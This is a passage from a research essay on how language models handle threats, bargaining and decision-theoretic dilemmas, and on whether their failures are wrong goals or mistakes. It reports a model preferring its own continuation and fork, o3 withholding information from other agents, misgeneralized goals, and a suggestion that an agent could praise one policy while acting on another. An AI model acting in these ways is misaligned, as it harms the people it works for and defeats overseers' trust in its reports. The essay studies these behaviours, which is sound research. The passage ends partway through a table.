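A further test used 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but the model could keep money from burning. Some used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatened a house with money inside. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference. With the three-step method, the probability that a model would act to save the money changed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. After fine-tuning, it changed by about 9 points. With the simple prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 if it didn't.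 These figures are rough because Oesterheld and colleagues calculated them from average squared changes.

The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to misgeneralization, because the training examples covered ordinary, money-burning and irrelevant threats but no situations without a threat, and training still changed the model's behaviour in such situations. The three-step method guards against this by adding the instructions about surrogate goals only when the model detects a money-burning threat, and otherwise using the original text. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested the other methods on stronger models too, so part of the gap between fine-tuning and the other methods may come from the difference in models. They also tested the fine-tuned model with the simple prompt, which had its own side effects.

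This is indirect evidence about refusing deals, because the researchers trained models to respond to one kind of threat as they did to another, not to refuse threats in general. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned in April 2024, often refused to translate the threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable three-step answers.

Their preliminary tests bear more directly on what models respond to. Some models almost never gave in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones, which suggests that they were responding to the form of a threat and paying little attention to the harm. The researchers offer a more charitable explanation. Someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has some reason to think the listener would mind, so a model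 trained on human writing might reasonably expect the listener to comply.

In one experiment, researchers added examples of threats to resist and threats to give in to, so that the model would behave more sensibly and with more variety. The threats to give in to included a kidnapper demanding a ransom, an employee who asks for a reasonable raise and will otherwise take inside knowledge to a competitor, and a competitor who wants a 15% discount and will otherwise open a shop nearby. Calling all of these "threats" did no damage in this experiment, because the model was instructed to weigh the cost of each demand against the harm. But if a developer used the same list to train refusal, the model would learn to reject a reasonable raise along with the ransom.

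### Evidence from the ultimatum game

Neither this experiment nor the closest work on bargaining directly tests whether models mistake deals for threats. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, can accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money and will never play again should accept any positive amount.

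In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models for the smallest share a responder should accept. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether each player was a human or an AI.

| Model | Average minimum share |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B, distilled) | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36% |
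| Mistral (7B) | 47% |

If Mistral acted on its average answer, it would turn down $4 out of $10 and receive nothing. This resembles the customer who refuses the supplier's goods, but the cause may be different. Mistral generally insisted on an equal split, which suggests a standard of fairness. Human proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and people often reject offers they consider greedy.

A high minimum can also be good strategy if the proposer knows about it in advance, because a proposer who expects any offer below half to be refused has a reason to offer half. In that case, the responder is the one making a threat. Rejecting $4 costs the responder $4, and the only financial reason to do it is to influence the offer. The prompts didn't state that the proposer would learn the responder's minimum, so the answers can't show whether the models were reasoning this way.

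The smaller Llama model asked for at least half in most versions, but accepted very small shares when it played for itself against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig asked the models only for the smallest share they would accept, and in no version did the proposer make a threat, so the results can't separate a dislike of unequal shares from a habit of refusing ultimatums. A test could separate them by pairing threats with legitimate deals that use nearly the same words and have the same amounts at stake.

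## Whether these failures are wrong goals or mistakes

A model that turns down $4 out of $10 may have misunderstood the game, or it may put more weight on an equal split than on money. Explaining the game again would help only if it had misunderstood. The same two explanations are possible for a system that cooperates because of a coin toss, defects against a near-copy or refuses a fair deal. Researchers first worked out the difference between a wrong goal and a lack of skill by studying agents in simple games.

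### The agent that ignored the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

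Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization when the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. In a capability failure, the agent does not act sensibly and may, for example, get stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. One averages over many rewards the agent might be pursuing, and the other over many "devices", which are policies without a goal. If the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. For example, a device that moved at random in four directions would take a particular 20-step route about once in a trillion attempts, whereas an agent heading for the end of the level might well take it.

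They borrowed the term from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, who set two conditions:

- **Capability:** the system could achieve the intended goal in the new situation. In practice, a better prompt or a little more training would be enough to make it do so.
- **Goal:** its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal but does fit another one, because it already performs some other task well.

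The system need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it.

In the researchers' main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a case of capability misgeneralization. The stuck agent scored higher than the one following the wrong partner, because doing nothing usually earns about zero.

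*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) less formally draws the same distinction between acting incompetently in new situations and competently advancing the wrong high-level goal.

### Applying the two conditions

Gemini and Claude cooperated more as coin-toss scores rose, although their instructions were to maximise their own points. Gemini, at least, probably meets the capability condition, since it adjusted its choices sensibly when the payoffs changed. Its behaviour also fits a different goal of cooperating with any player that has a high score. But it fits the intended goal equally well if Gemini falsely believed that the score predicted the other player's move. Shah and colleagues' conditions concern only behaviour, so they can't separate these explanations.

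A system that cooperates only with exact copies would probably meet the capability condition too, because it already cooperates in some games and might need only a short explanation to do so in others. Its behaviour would fit the goal of helping its copies, or of never risking exploitation by anyone else. Whether it has failed depends on what its developers intended, since causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting against a near-copy. This case is also largely hypothetical, and the nearest example is Claude Fable 5.1's preference for its own continuation and fork in one version of Perrault and Wilder's experiment.

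Whether a refused deal reflects a wrong goal or a mistake may depend on what the system does next. Suppose a purchasing agent refuses to pay 60 for goods worth 100 because the supplier attached a condition. If it then buys the goods from another seller who charges 80 and sets no conditions, it has skilfully pursued a wrong goal, something like "never give in to a condition". If it leaves its owner without the goods, it may have misread the supplier's letter.

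A single move in a text game is much weaker evidence of a goal than a run through a CoinRun level. Cooperating takes no skill, and almost any consistent pattern of choices can be described as pursuing a goal. A system choosing at random would cooperate half the time, so a cooperative answer is at most twice as likely from a system with a goal as from a random one. Repeating the question can rule out chance, but not a fixed habit of cooperating when the score is high.

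One of Shah and colleagues' own examples has a similar problem. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown numbers and then did a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but many people would call the question a silly mistake.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) objects that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a wrong goal can also make a system incompetent. An image classifier that learns to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the picture is good at spotting rulers but bad at diagnosing cancer. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the study of the sphere-following agent, said in an interview for the review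 that researchers can't really say such systems have learned a goal, and that a system may be "just following the wrong heuristic".

Researchers can sometimes predict a system's behaviour without deciding whether a failure reflects a wrong goal or a mistake. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to pursue one object, or two objects in successive stages of training. The researchers then let the agents choose between two objects in new environments and measured how often they picked each. They aim to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. A developer could likewise try to predict how often a system will refuse a supplier's terms without deciding whether refusal is its goal.

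### The case for mistakes

On the simplest account, the system has the right goal but makes a mistake in pursuing it. A customer that refuses a supplier's fair terms is worse off by its own standard. The models that cooperated because of coin tosses mostly justified their choice by the points they expected to earn. If they came to believe that the coins predicted nothing, their own reasoning would favor defecting.

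The error may be in a belief or in the step from a belief to a choice. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. In one case, a student may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is right if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. Six small models first estimated the probability from the evidence alone. They then saw the costs, estimated the probability again and made a decision.

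The models often changed their estimates once they saw the costs, although the evidence was the same. When they answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer.

The method would also apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a model can make a mistake without having a wrong goal. It might falsely believe, because of coin tosses, that the other player has an 80% chance of copying its choice. Or it might correctly put this chance at zero but fail to act on that belief, cooperating even though it is trying to maximise its own points.

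In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found direct examples of a model not acting on what it could report. They placed gpt-oss-20b in a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Its estimated beliefs about its position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. Okcu and colleagues caution that these measurements don't identify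 the cause of each failure. The results do suggest that a model can have the information it needs and still choose badly, with no sign that it is pursuing a different goal.

### The case for wrong goals

Ngo and colleagues explain why more skill might not remove these failures, even though calling them mistakes suggests that it would. Suppose an agent plans with two learned components, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions will usually reduce blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they can make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, a negotiating agent that scores outcomes highest when it never accepts a condition might at first overlook conditions in politely worded letters. With better predictions, it would notice them and turn down more good deals.

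Training on a strategic game can also change choices that involve no strategy. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. It then behaved more selfishly in other tasks, including the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say.

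The recipient in a dictator game makes no choice, so the model can't be misjudging a link between two choices. A move towards causal decision theory doesn't explain the change either, because nobody else's behaviour depends on or reflects the model's decision. A change in the model's values would explain it, and so would a smaller change in how the model interprets its task, if training taught it to maximise its own points when a question is about points.

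Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten agents running the same model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. They were told to maximise the group's revenue, and sending information carried no penalty. In one version, a program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. In another, the program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them.

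OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when the program answered requests, but only 15% when o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it could do the work but withheld information. However, the experiment doesn't perfectly separate ability from willingness to share. The smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version and reached 50% of the best result, but fell to 17% when the program made the requests. Automating the requests seems to have changed its behaviour as well as made its job easier. The experiment also can't show whether training produced the withholding, since the researchers tested finished models.

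### The case for neither

In Newcomb's problem, two people can want only money, agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time and has already filled the boxes, and still disagree about whether to take one box or both. They want the same thing, and no fact would settle their disagreement.

Agents with different decision rules differ in how they turn beliefs and goals into a choice. Each can calculate the expected values the other uses and still consider them the wrong ones to use. Likewise, a system that defects against a near-copy of itself may have exact information about how often their choices match, and its only goal may be to score points for itself.

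Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that such differences would not disappear as an AI improved itself. An AI that plays poker badly or doesn't understand general relativity can be expected to fix the problem as its general abilities grow, but an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to stop wanting them. Yudkowsky argues that a bad decision theory would also persist, because an agent uses its current theory to judge any proposed replacement.

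However, a CDT agent would make some changes, but only where they can affect what its copies do. Suppose it can rewrite its own code tonight and will play prisoner's dilemmas tomorrow. If someone will copy it after the rewrite, adopting a rule of cooperating with copies will cause those copies to cooperate too, so the agent would adopt the rule. If someone copied it yesterday, the rewrite can't affect that copy, so the agent would continue to defect against it.

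This account fits the near-copy case best, because the theories disagree about it. It doesn't explain cooperating based on coin tosses or refusing a supplier's fair terms, both of which are errors under CDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT).

### Four tests

The three accounts predict different responses to questions, information, losses and a chance to change the rule.

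| Test | If it is a mistake | If it is a wrong goal | If it is a different decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the choice was an error | The system agrees, at least once someone explains the error | It may know what its developers wanted, but chooses the same way again | It disagrees and defends the choice |
| Supply the missing information | The choice changes | The choice stays the same | The choice changes only if the information matters under its theory |
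| Let it see what the choice costs | It stops | It continues, unless the cost falls on something it values | It continues if its theory recommends doing so |
| Let it revise the rule or design a successor | It removes the error | It keeps the goal | It depends on the theory, and CDT would make some changes |

One way to test whether a failure reflects a wrong goal or a mistake is to ask the system. Okcu and colleagues used a simple version of this test when they asked about blocked moves, though it covered only three illustrative failures in a grid world. Asking about decisions that involve other agents is less reliable, because Kimi's answer about cooperation changed with the wording of the question. Training can also affect what a system reports. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent trained on correct labels to judge whether code works. The agent might learn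 to give the right answer or the answer a human engineer would give. These differ only on code that would fool the engineer, which is where the developers need an honest answer.

**Supplying information.** Kundu and colleagues nearly ran this test. They told models that a similarity score came from dice or coins, but the same prompt still described the other player as similar. To test refused deals, an experimenter could show the system that the supplier has another buyer at the same price. A system that had mistaken the offer for a threat should then accept it.

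More reasoning can change a model's choice without any new facts, but not always in the direction developers want. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports on a model playing a one-shot public goods game, in which contributing costs the player but benefits the group. The model cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. Reasoning made the model worse if the developers wanted it to help the group, but corrected a mistake if they wanted it to maximise its own payoff. An experimenter therefore has to specify the intended goal before running the test.

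The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is the clearest case of persistence despite penalties, because it could see them mounting. Even so, it may have lacked a skill rather than had a wrong goal. Its partner was reliable throughout training, so it may never have learned to treat penalties as a sign that the partner was wrong.

Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas lasted one move, so the models never saw what they lost by cooperating with an unrelated player. A longer test could tell the model its losses after each game and give it a new opponent every time, so that it had no reason to build a reputation. A model that had misread the scores should learn to ignore them. The test would be less informative about near-copies, because a follower of CDT could earn nothing in game after game and still maintain that cooperating would have earned even less, given what each opponent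 did.

**Allowing reflection.** *Reflective stability*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. Existing experiments mostly measure stated opinions instead. In the Kimi note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as its preferred theory in all 100 answers. This doesn't show that either model would act on FDT or build a successor that did. A closer test would be to have a model write instructions for an agent that will play in its place, then compare them with the model's own moves.

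Passing this test doesn't show that a model's rule is correct. *How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common practice of justifying a decision theory partly by intuitions about particular cases. Such intuitions differ from person to person. Trained models have a further problem, because the same training may have produced both the rule and the intuitions that support it.

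### Stable flaws in competent systems

A system may be highly capable and still keep a flawed decision rule. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a superintelligent system could make obviously bad choices in rare situations. He calls such a weakness an Achilles heel if it has four properties:

- design or training can introduce it
- it remains in the system over time
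- it causes failures in unusual situations
- it does little or no harm in ordinary ones

One of Casper's examples can be described as a choice between taking one of two boxes and taking neither. A predictor puts $3 in the box she expects the agent to leave and a debt of $1 in the box she expects it to take. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the debt is in box A. Under CDT, box A is worth 3 − 4*q* dollars and box B is worth 4*q* − 1 dollars. These add up to $2, so at least one box always seems to be worth $1 or more, and the agent takes it. If the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every time it plays.

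Trusting resemblance fits Casper's description best among the failures in dealings with other agents. The rule would do little harm as long as most agents that looked similar chose alike, but it would fail when someone forged a score. By contrast, refusing every conditional offer would be easy to notice in an agent that negotiates every day.

Casper doesn't claim that such flaws are permanent. A system may be able to work around a weakness it learns about, or leave it out of a successor it builds. He argues that an agent with any reasonably useful decision theory will recognise the theory's mistakes when using it to decide which theory to follow. This is more optimistic than Yudkowsky's view, but the correction can be incomplete, as with the CDT agent that still defects against yesterday's copy.

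Casper's paper surveys thought experiments and doesn't test any trained system. He also judges a decision theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, a standard that many defenders of CDT reject. He does say, though, that the hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build systems that had both such flaws and general intelligence at or above the human level.

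### Why the label matters

A developer who misdiagnoses a failure may choose a remedy that does nothing. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' beliefs, their decisions, or both. Training beliefs improved them but did not necessarily improve decisions, and vice versa. A model that draws the wrong conclusion from coin tosses might therefore gain little from practice at calculating payoffs.

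Yamin and colleagues addressed both problems by training models to keep their original probability estimate and take the action that followed from it. Both kinds of error fell, but the two improvements carried over differently to new situations. Models trained to give short answers applied the costs almost as well in new subject areas as in familiar ones, but less well when the costs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance premium. Their estimates stayed steady when the form was new but shifted two to three times as much when the subject was new. A developer who tested these models only on new subjects could miss that they apply costs less well in unfamiliar forms.

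In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, models that lacked competence also needed different help from models that withheld information. The less competent models performed roughly twice as well when given explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished work immediately. A small bonus for sharing information worked better for models that had been withholding it.

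Training on examples that separate the cue from the basis can help whether the failure is a wrong goal or a mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test levels. Such examples could also correct a false belief about similarity scores or a habit of refusing conditional offers. With near-copies, however, the developer first has to choose between CDT and its rivals.

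Whether a failure is a wrong goal or a mistake matters most when the remedy is to make the system more capable. A tool that measured how closely two agents resembled each other would help a system that was trying to find linked choices but was bad at spotting them. If the system had instead come to value resemblance for its own sake, the tool would help it find more lookalikes to give points to.

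## Whether more capable models outgrow these errors

A model that cooperates because of a coin toss may be reasoning badly, in which case a better reasoner should stop doing so. Gemini, for instance, followed the payoffs more exactly when it reasoned longer about similarity scores. Defecting against a near-copy is harder to outgrow, because causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it and a model can follow CDT without making a reasoning error. More capable models reject CDT's answers more often in questionnaires, but researchers know much less about whether those models also act differently.

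### The trend in stated opinions

The best evidence comes from DTBench, the benchmark that researchers also used to measure Kimi's move towards CDT. It has 130 questions about a model's own attitudes and 407 questions with correct answers, such as one asking what CDT would recommend in a particular case. Researchers can therefore compare a model's understanding of the theories with its preference between them. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

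In the benchmark's 2024 results, models that understood the theories better agreed more with evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Understanding and agreement with EDT also both rose when Anthropic let a model use more computing on each answer.

The pattern is much stronger for some companies' models than for others. In a later analysis by the benchmark's team, the correlation between understanding and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's, and 0.78 for all developers except Anthropic (1 is a perfect correlation). But release date predicts the opinions of Anthropic's flagship models just as well as understanding does. Newer models also learned from different text and went through different training, and either could have changed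 their opinions.

Greater consistency doesn't seem to fully explain why more capable models favour EDT more often. If it did, all models would lean equally towards EDT, and the more capable ones would just apply that leaning more consistently. But in tests with groups of questions about the same scenario, a model's general skill still helped to predict its opinion after accounting for how well it understood that scenario.

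### EDT or FDT

DTBench can't easily show which alternative to CDT a model prefers, because EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answers to nearly all of its questions. Claude Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic system card.

Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT. But no expert had labelled what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count depends on the model's own reading of the theory. The figures could also be the same if the model chose its answer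 first and attributed it to FDT afterwards.

One of the 12 cases is a puzzle called XOR blackmail. An agent may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends losing $100 million instead of $150 million. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't prevent scandals. If the chance of a scandal is *s*, the average losses in millions are:

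- an agent that always refuses: 150*s*
- an agent that always pays: 150*s* + 100(1 − *s*)

The second agent gets a letter and pays whenever there is no scandal. If *s* is 1%, this agent loses $100.5 million on average, compared with $1.5 million for an agent that refuses to pay.

Mythos 5 set out most of this reasoning and refused. It also identified the puzzle as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and noted that "no" was the expected answer. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real demand it didn't recognise.

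Opus 4.7's departures from EDT aren't clear evidence that it favours FDT either. Cooper, a researcher who analysed its DTBench answers, found 17 relevant questions on which it didn't fully agree with EDT. She thinks FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so the model departed from both theories there. Only 2 were cases like XOR blackmail, where the theories differ because FDT chooses the policy that would have been best before the blackmail letter arrived.

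Cooper left out another 16 questions because they also test something else. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same.

### The smoking lesion

The usual way to separate FDT from the simplest form of EDT is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Suppose that 20 people in 100 have the lesion, and that they all get cancer and nobody else does. If 16 of those 20 smoke, and so do 16 of the other 80, the figures are:

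| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion and get cancer | 16 | 4 |
| Have neither | 16 | 64 |
| Share who get cancer | 50% | About 6% |

On a simple reading of EDT, a person who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of a 50% chance of cancer instead of 6%. CDT and FDT recommend smoking.

Many defenders of EDT think it recommends smoking too. Their argument, the tickle defence, is that the lesion must affect the choice through something the person can notice, such as a craving. Suppose the 32 smokers are exactly the people who feel the craving. Someone who feels it already knows her chance of cancer is 50%, so resisting it would not be evidence of a lower chance. DTBench has very few problems of this kind, partly because it doesn't assume that EDT recommends abstaining.

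### Leading models on three puzzles

*Opus 4.7 Part 1* mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion to look for FDT by checking whether a model both smokes and takes one box. Older models had already shown this pattern in an informal test in early 2026, when a blogger asked seven of them (Gemini 3, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-Max, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.2) for their personal answers to well-known puzzles. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six said they would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer, and Qwen declined to say whether it would.

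Taking one box goes against CDT, and smoking goes against the simplest form of EDT. Doing both fits FDT, but it fits EDT with the tickle defence equally well.

All seven models also answered "one third" to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter wakes her only on Monday. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on Monday, gives her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wakes her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? People who answer "one third" point out that only a third of all awakenings follow heads. Others answer "one half", arguing that she has learned nothing new about the coin. The puzzle is about what to believe, so the models' agreement on it is no evidence of how they would treat linked choices.

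### Changing the prize

The blogger then asked whether the models would still take one box if the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of $1 million. In the original problem, someone unsure which theory is right has a strong reason to take one box, because she could gain $999,000 if EDT is right and would lose only $1,000 if CDT is. With the smaller prize, she could gain at most $1.

Of the six models that answered, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Gemini kept its answer but lost much of its confidence. The blogger thought that the models that switched had been calculating expected value, not reasoning from principle. But EDT is itself a principle for calculating expected value, and with a predictor who is right 99% of the time it now recommends both boxes:

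- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

FDT gives the same figures, and CDT recommends taking both boxes regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT and FDT, taking one box is right only if the predictor is correct more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek worked this out and switched to taking both boxes. Grok got nearly the same two values but still took one box, which is a mistake under all three theories. The other models may have assumed a nearly perfect predictor, since the question didn't specify its accuracy.

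Grok's answer suggests that it had learned "take one box" as a rule for anything that looks like Newcomb's problem. But this was one answer from one conversation, in a small, informal test.

### Applying a theory or repeating an answer

Philosophers' writing alone would probably lead models to favour two boxes, but models also learn from online forums. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, cites a 2013 survey in which 63% of users of the forum LessWrong favoured one box and 7% favoured two. All nine models in the post's test took one box, although one at first declined to choose. Preliminary results also suggested that models were less likely to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box, even though the two problems have much the same structure. A model that applied EDT or FDT consistently would treat them alike.

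The opinions a model gives also depend on whose views it is considering. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

Disguised versions of familiar puzzles provide better evidence. One of Cooper's 13 questions has the same structure as a smoking lesion problem in which FDT recommends the equivalent of smoking, as does EDT with the tickle defence. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. Other leading models had given the standard answer when the question was explicitly about smoking.

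A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, used an algorithm to vary the wording and type of Newcomb-type problems. Across 5,760 answers, models supported evidential decision theory (EDT) 84% of the time on average, so the preference doesn't depend on a few famous examples. However, the models answered 94% of questions about EDT correctly and only 49% of those about causal decision theory (CDT). Since they often couldn't work out what CDT recommends, their preference for EDT doesn't come from considering CDT carefully and rejecting it.

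### Why rewriting itself might not help

A capable agent might also improve its decision rule by rewriting its own code. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that CDT fails a strict test of rationality in Newcomb's problem because it recommends switching to a different theory. But according to Yudkowsky, that theory is not FDT, for the same reason that a CDT agent would still defect against a copy made before the rewrite.

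Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will choose between Newcomb's boxes at noon. The predictor reads the agent's code and is right 99% of the time.

1. **The predictor reads the code at 8 a.m.** If the agent has become a one-boxer, this causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the box. The agent can expect $990,000 if it makes the change and $11,000 if it doesn't, so CDT recommends making it.
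2. **The predictor read the code at 6 a.m.** No rewrite can change what is in the box, so CDT recommends remaining a two-boxer and getting the extra $1,000.
3. **The agent might face either prediction.** By CDT's standard, the best new rule is to take one box if the predictor read the code after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor read it before.

A good predictor could have foreseen at 6 a.m. that the agent would turn itself into an unconditional one-boxer, and filled the box. An agent using CDT ignores this because rewriting itself doesn't cause the earlier prediction. It still ignores this under the new rule, so it has no reason to correct itself later. Yudkowsky calls such an agent "Son-of-CDT".

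An agent that never expected to face a prediction made before it rewrote itself would have no reason to include an exception for such predictions, and might simply adopt a rule of one-boxing. But many links between language models predate any rewrite. If two models reason alike because they trained on the same text, neither can change why they are alike by rewriting itself. Son-of-CDT would therefore still defect against the other model, however closely their choices matched.

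Yudkowsky also expects such agents to do badly in bargaining. In his example, a CDT agent deals with an agent that rejects any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats this demand as fixed, so it builds successors that accept it. It ignores the possibility that the other agent makes this demand only because it predicts the successors will give in.

### Being able to reason well and being disposed to

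Yudkowsky's argument starts with an agent that evaluates every change by CDT, whereas language models learn many decision-making habits from people. In an online debate about his argument, one participant expected AI systems to pick up parts of FDT this way. People vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election, and they admire those who keep their word when they would gain by breaking it. The participant thought these habits would survive reflection because they are useful. But a habit learned from people can be lost in later training, as Kimi's opinion of CDT shows.

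Another participant thought developers should aim for an AI that judges decision theories by argument, as human philosophers do, instead of by the standards of the theory it already has. The AI would need both the ability to reason this way and the motivation to follow its conclusions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between the capability to do philosophy well and the disposition to do it. Part of philosophy is working out how a concept that is clear in familiar cases applies to unfamiliar ones, which he compares to an AI system generalizing beyond its training cases. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. For instance, a system might know exactly how people would apply their concept of manipulation to a new case and still not act on that knowledge.

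Carlsmith thinks the disposition may be hard to train because philosophical work is difficult to evaluate, and some questions may have no answer that is correct for every rational being. Decision theory has the same difficulty. A developer can grade a model on whether it knows what CDT recommends, but can't grade its judgment about whether to follow CDT without first taking a side. Carlsmith also argues that many philosophical mistakes would not be catastrophic, and that an AI that is unsure can often ask people what they want.

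### From opinions to conduct

A model's behavior can differ from its stated opinions even when those opinions are very stable. GPT-5.6 Sol always named FDT when asked which decision theory it preferred in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*. Yet in Perrault and Wilder's repeated evaluation it mostly kept its credits, although helping copies would have earned it more on average. The prompt may have led it to treat its own credits as the goal, but even so, its stated support for FDT was a poor predictor of its behavior.

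A model may have a reason to misstate its policy. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that an agent facing an unreliable predictor could gain by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes.

Researchers could treat the trend in opinions as evidence about behaviour only if they showed that models with higher EDT or FDT scores also choose differently when something is at stake and they don't recognise the situation from the literature. They would need to compare models of similar age and training, because release dates predict opinions so well.

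If later models cooperate more because they reason better, they should cooperate more with an updated version of themselves that matches their choices 95% of the time, but not with a lookalike that decides by coin toss. If they cooperate more with both, they may only have become more generous or more easily misled by resemblance.

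## How to find and reduce these errors before deployment

A full test compares how a model treats four players: an updated version of itself, a lookalike that chooses by coin toss, a player that looks nothing like the model but usually makes the same choice, and an unrelated player that chooses at random.

### A test with four cells

The test varies the cue and the basis separately. For the three failures, the cases could be:

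| | Cue and basis | Cue only | Basis only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting resemblance (cue: same name and style; basis: linked choices) | An updated version that matches the model's choice 95 times in 100 | A model with the same name and style that tosses a coin | A rival company's model, different in name and style, that matches 95 times in 100 | An unrelated program that picks at random |
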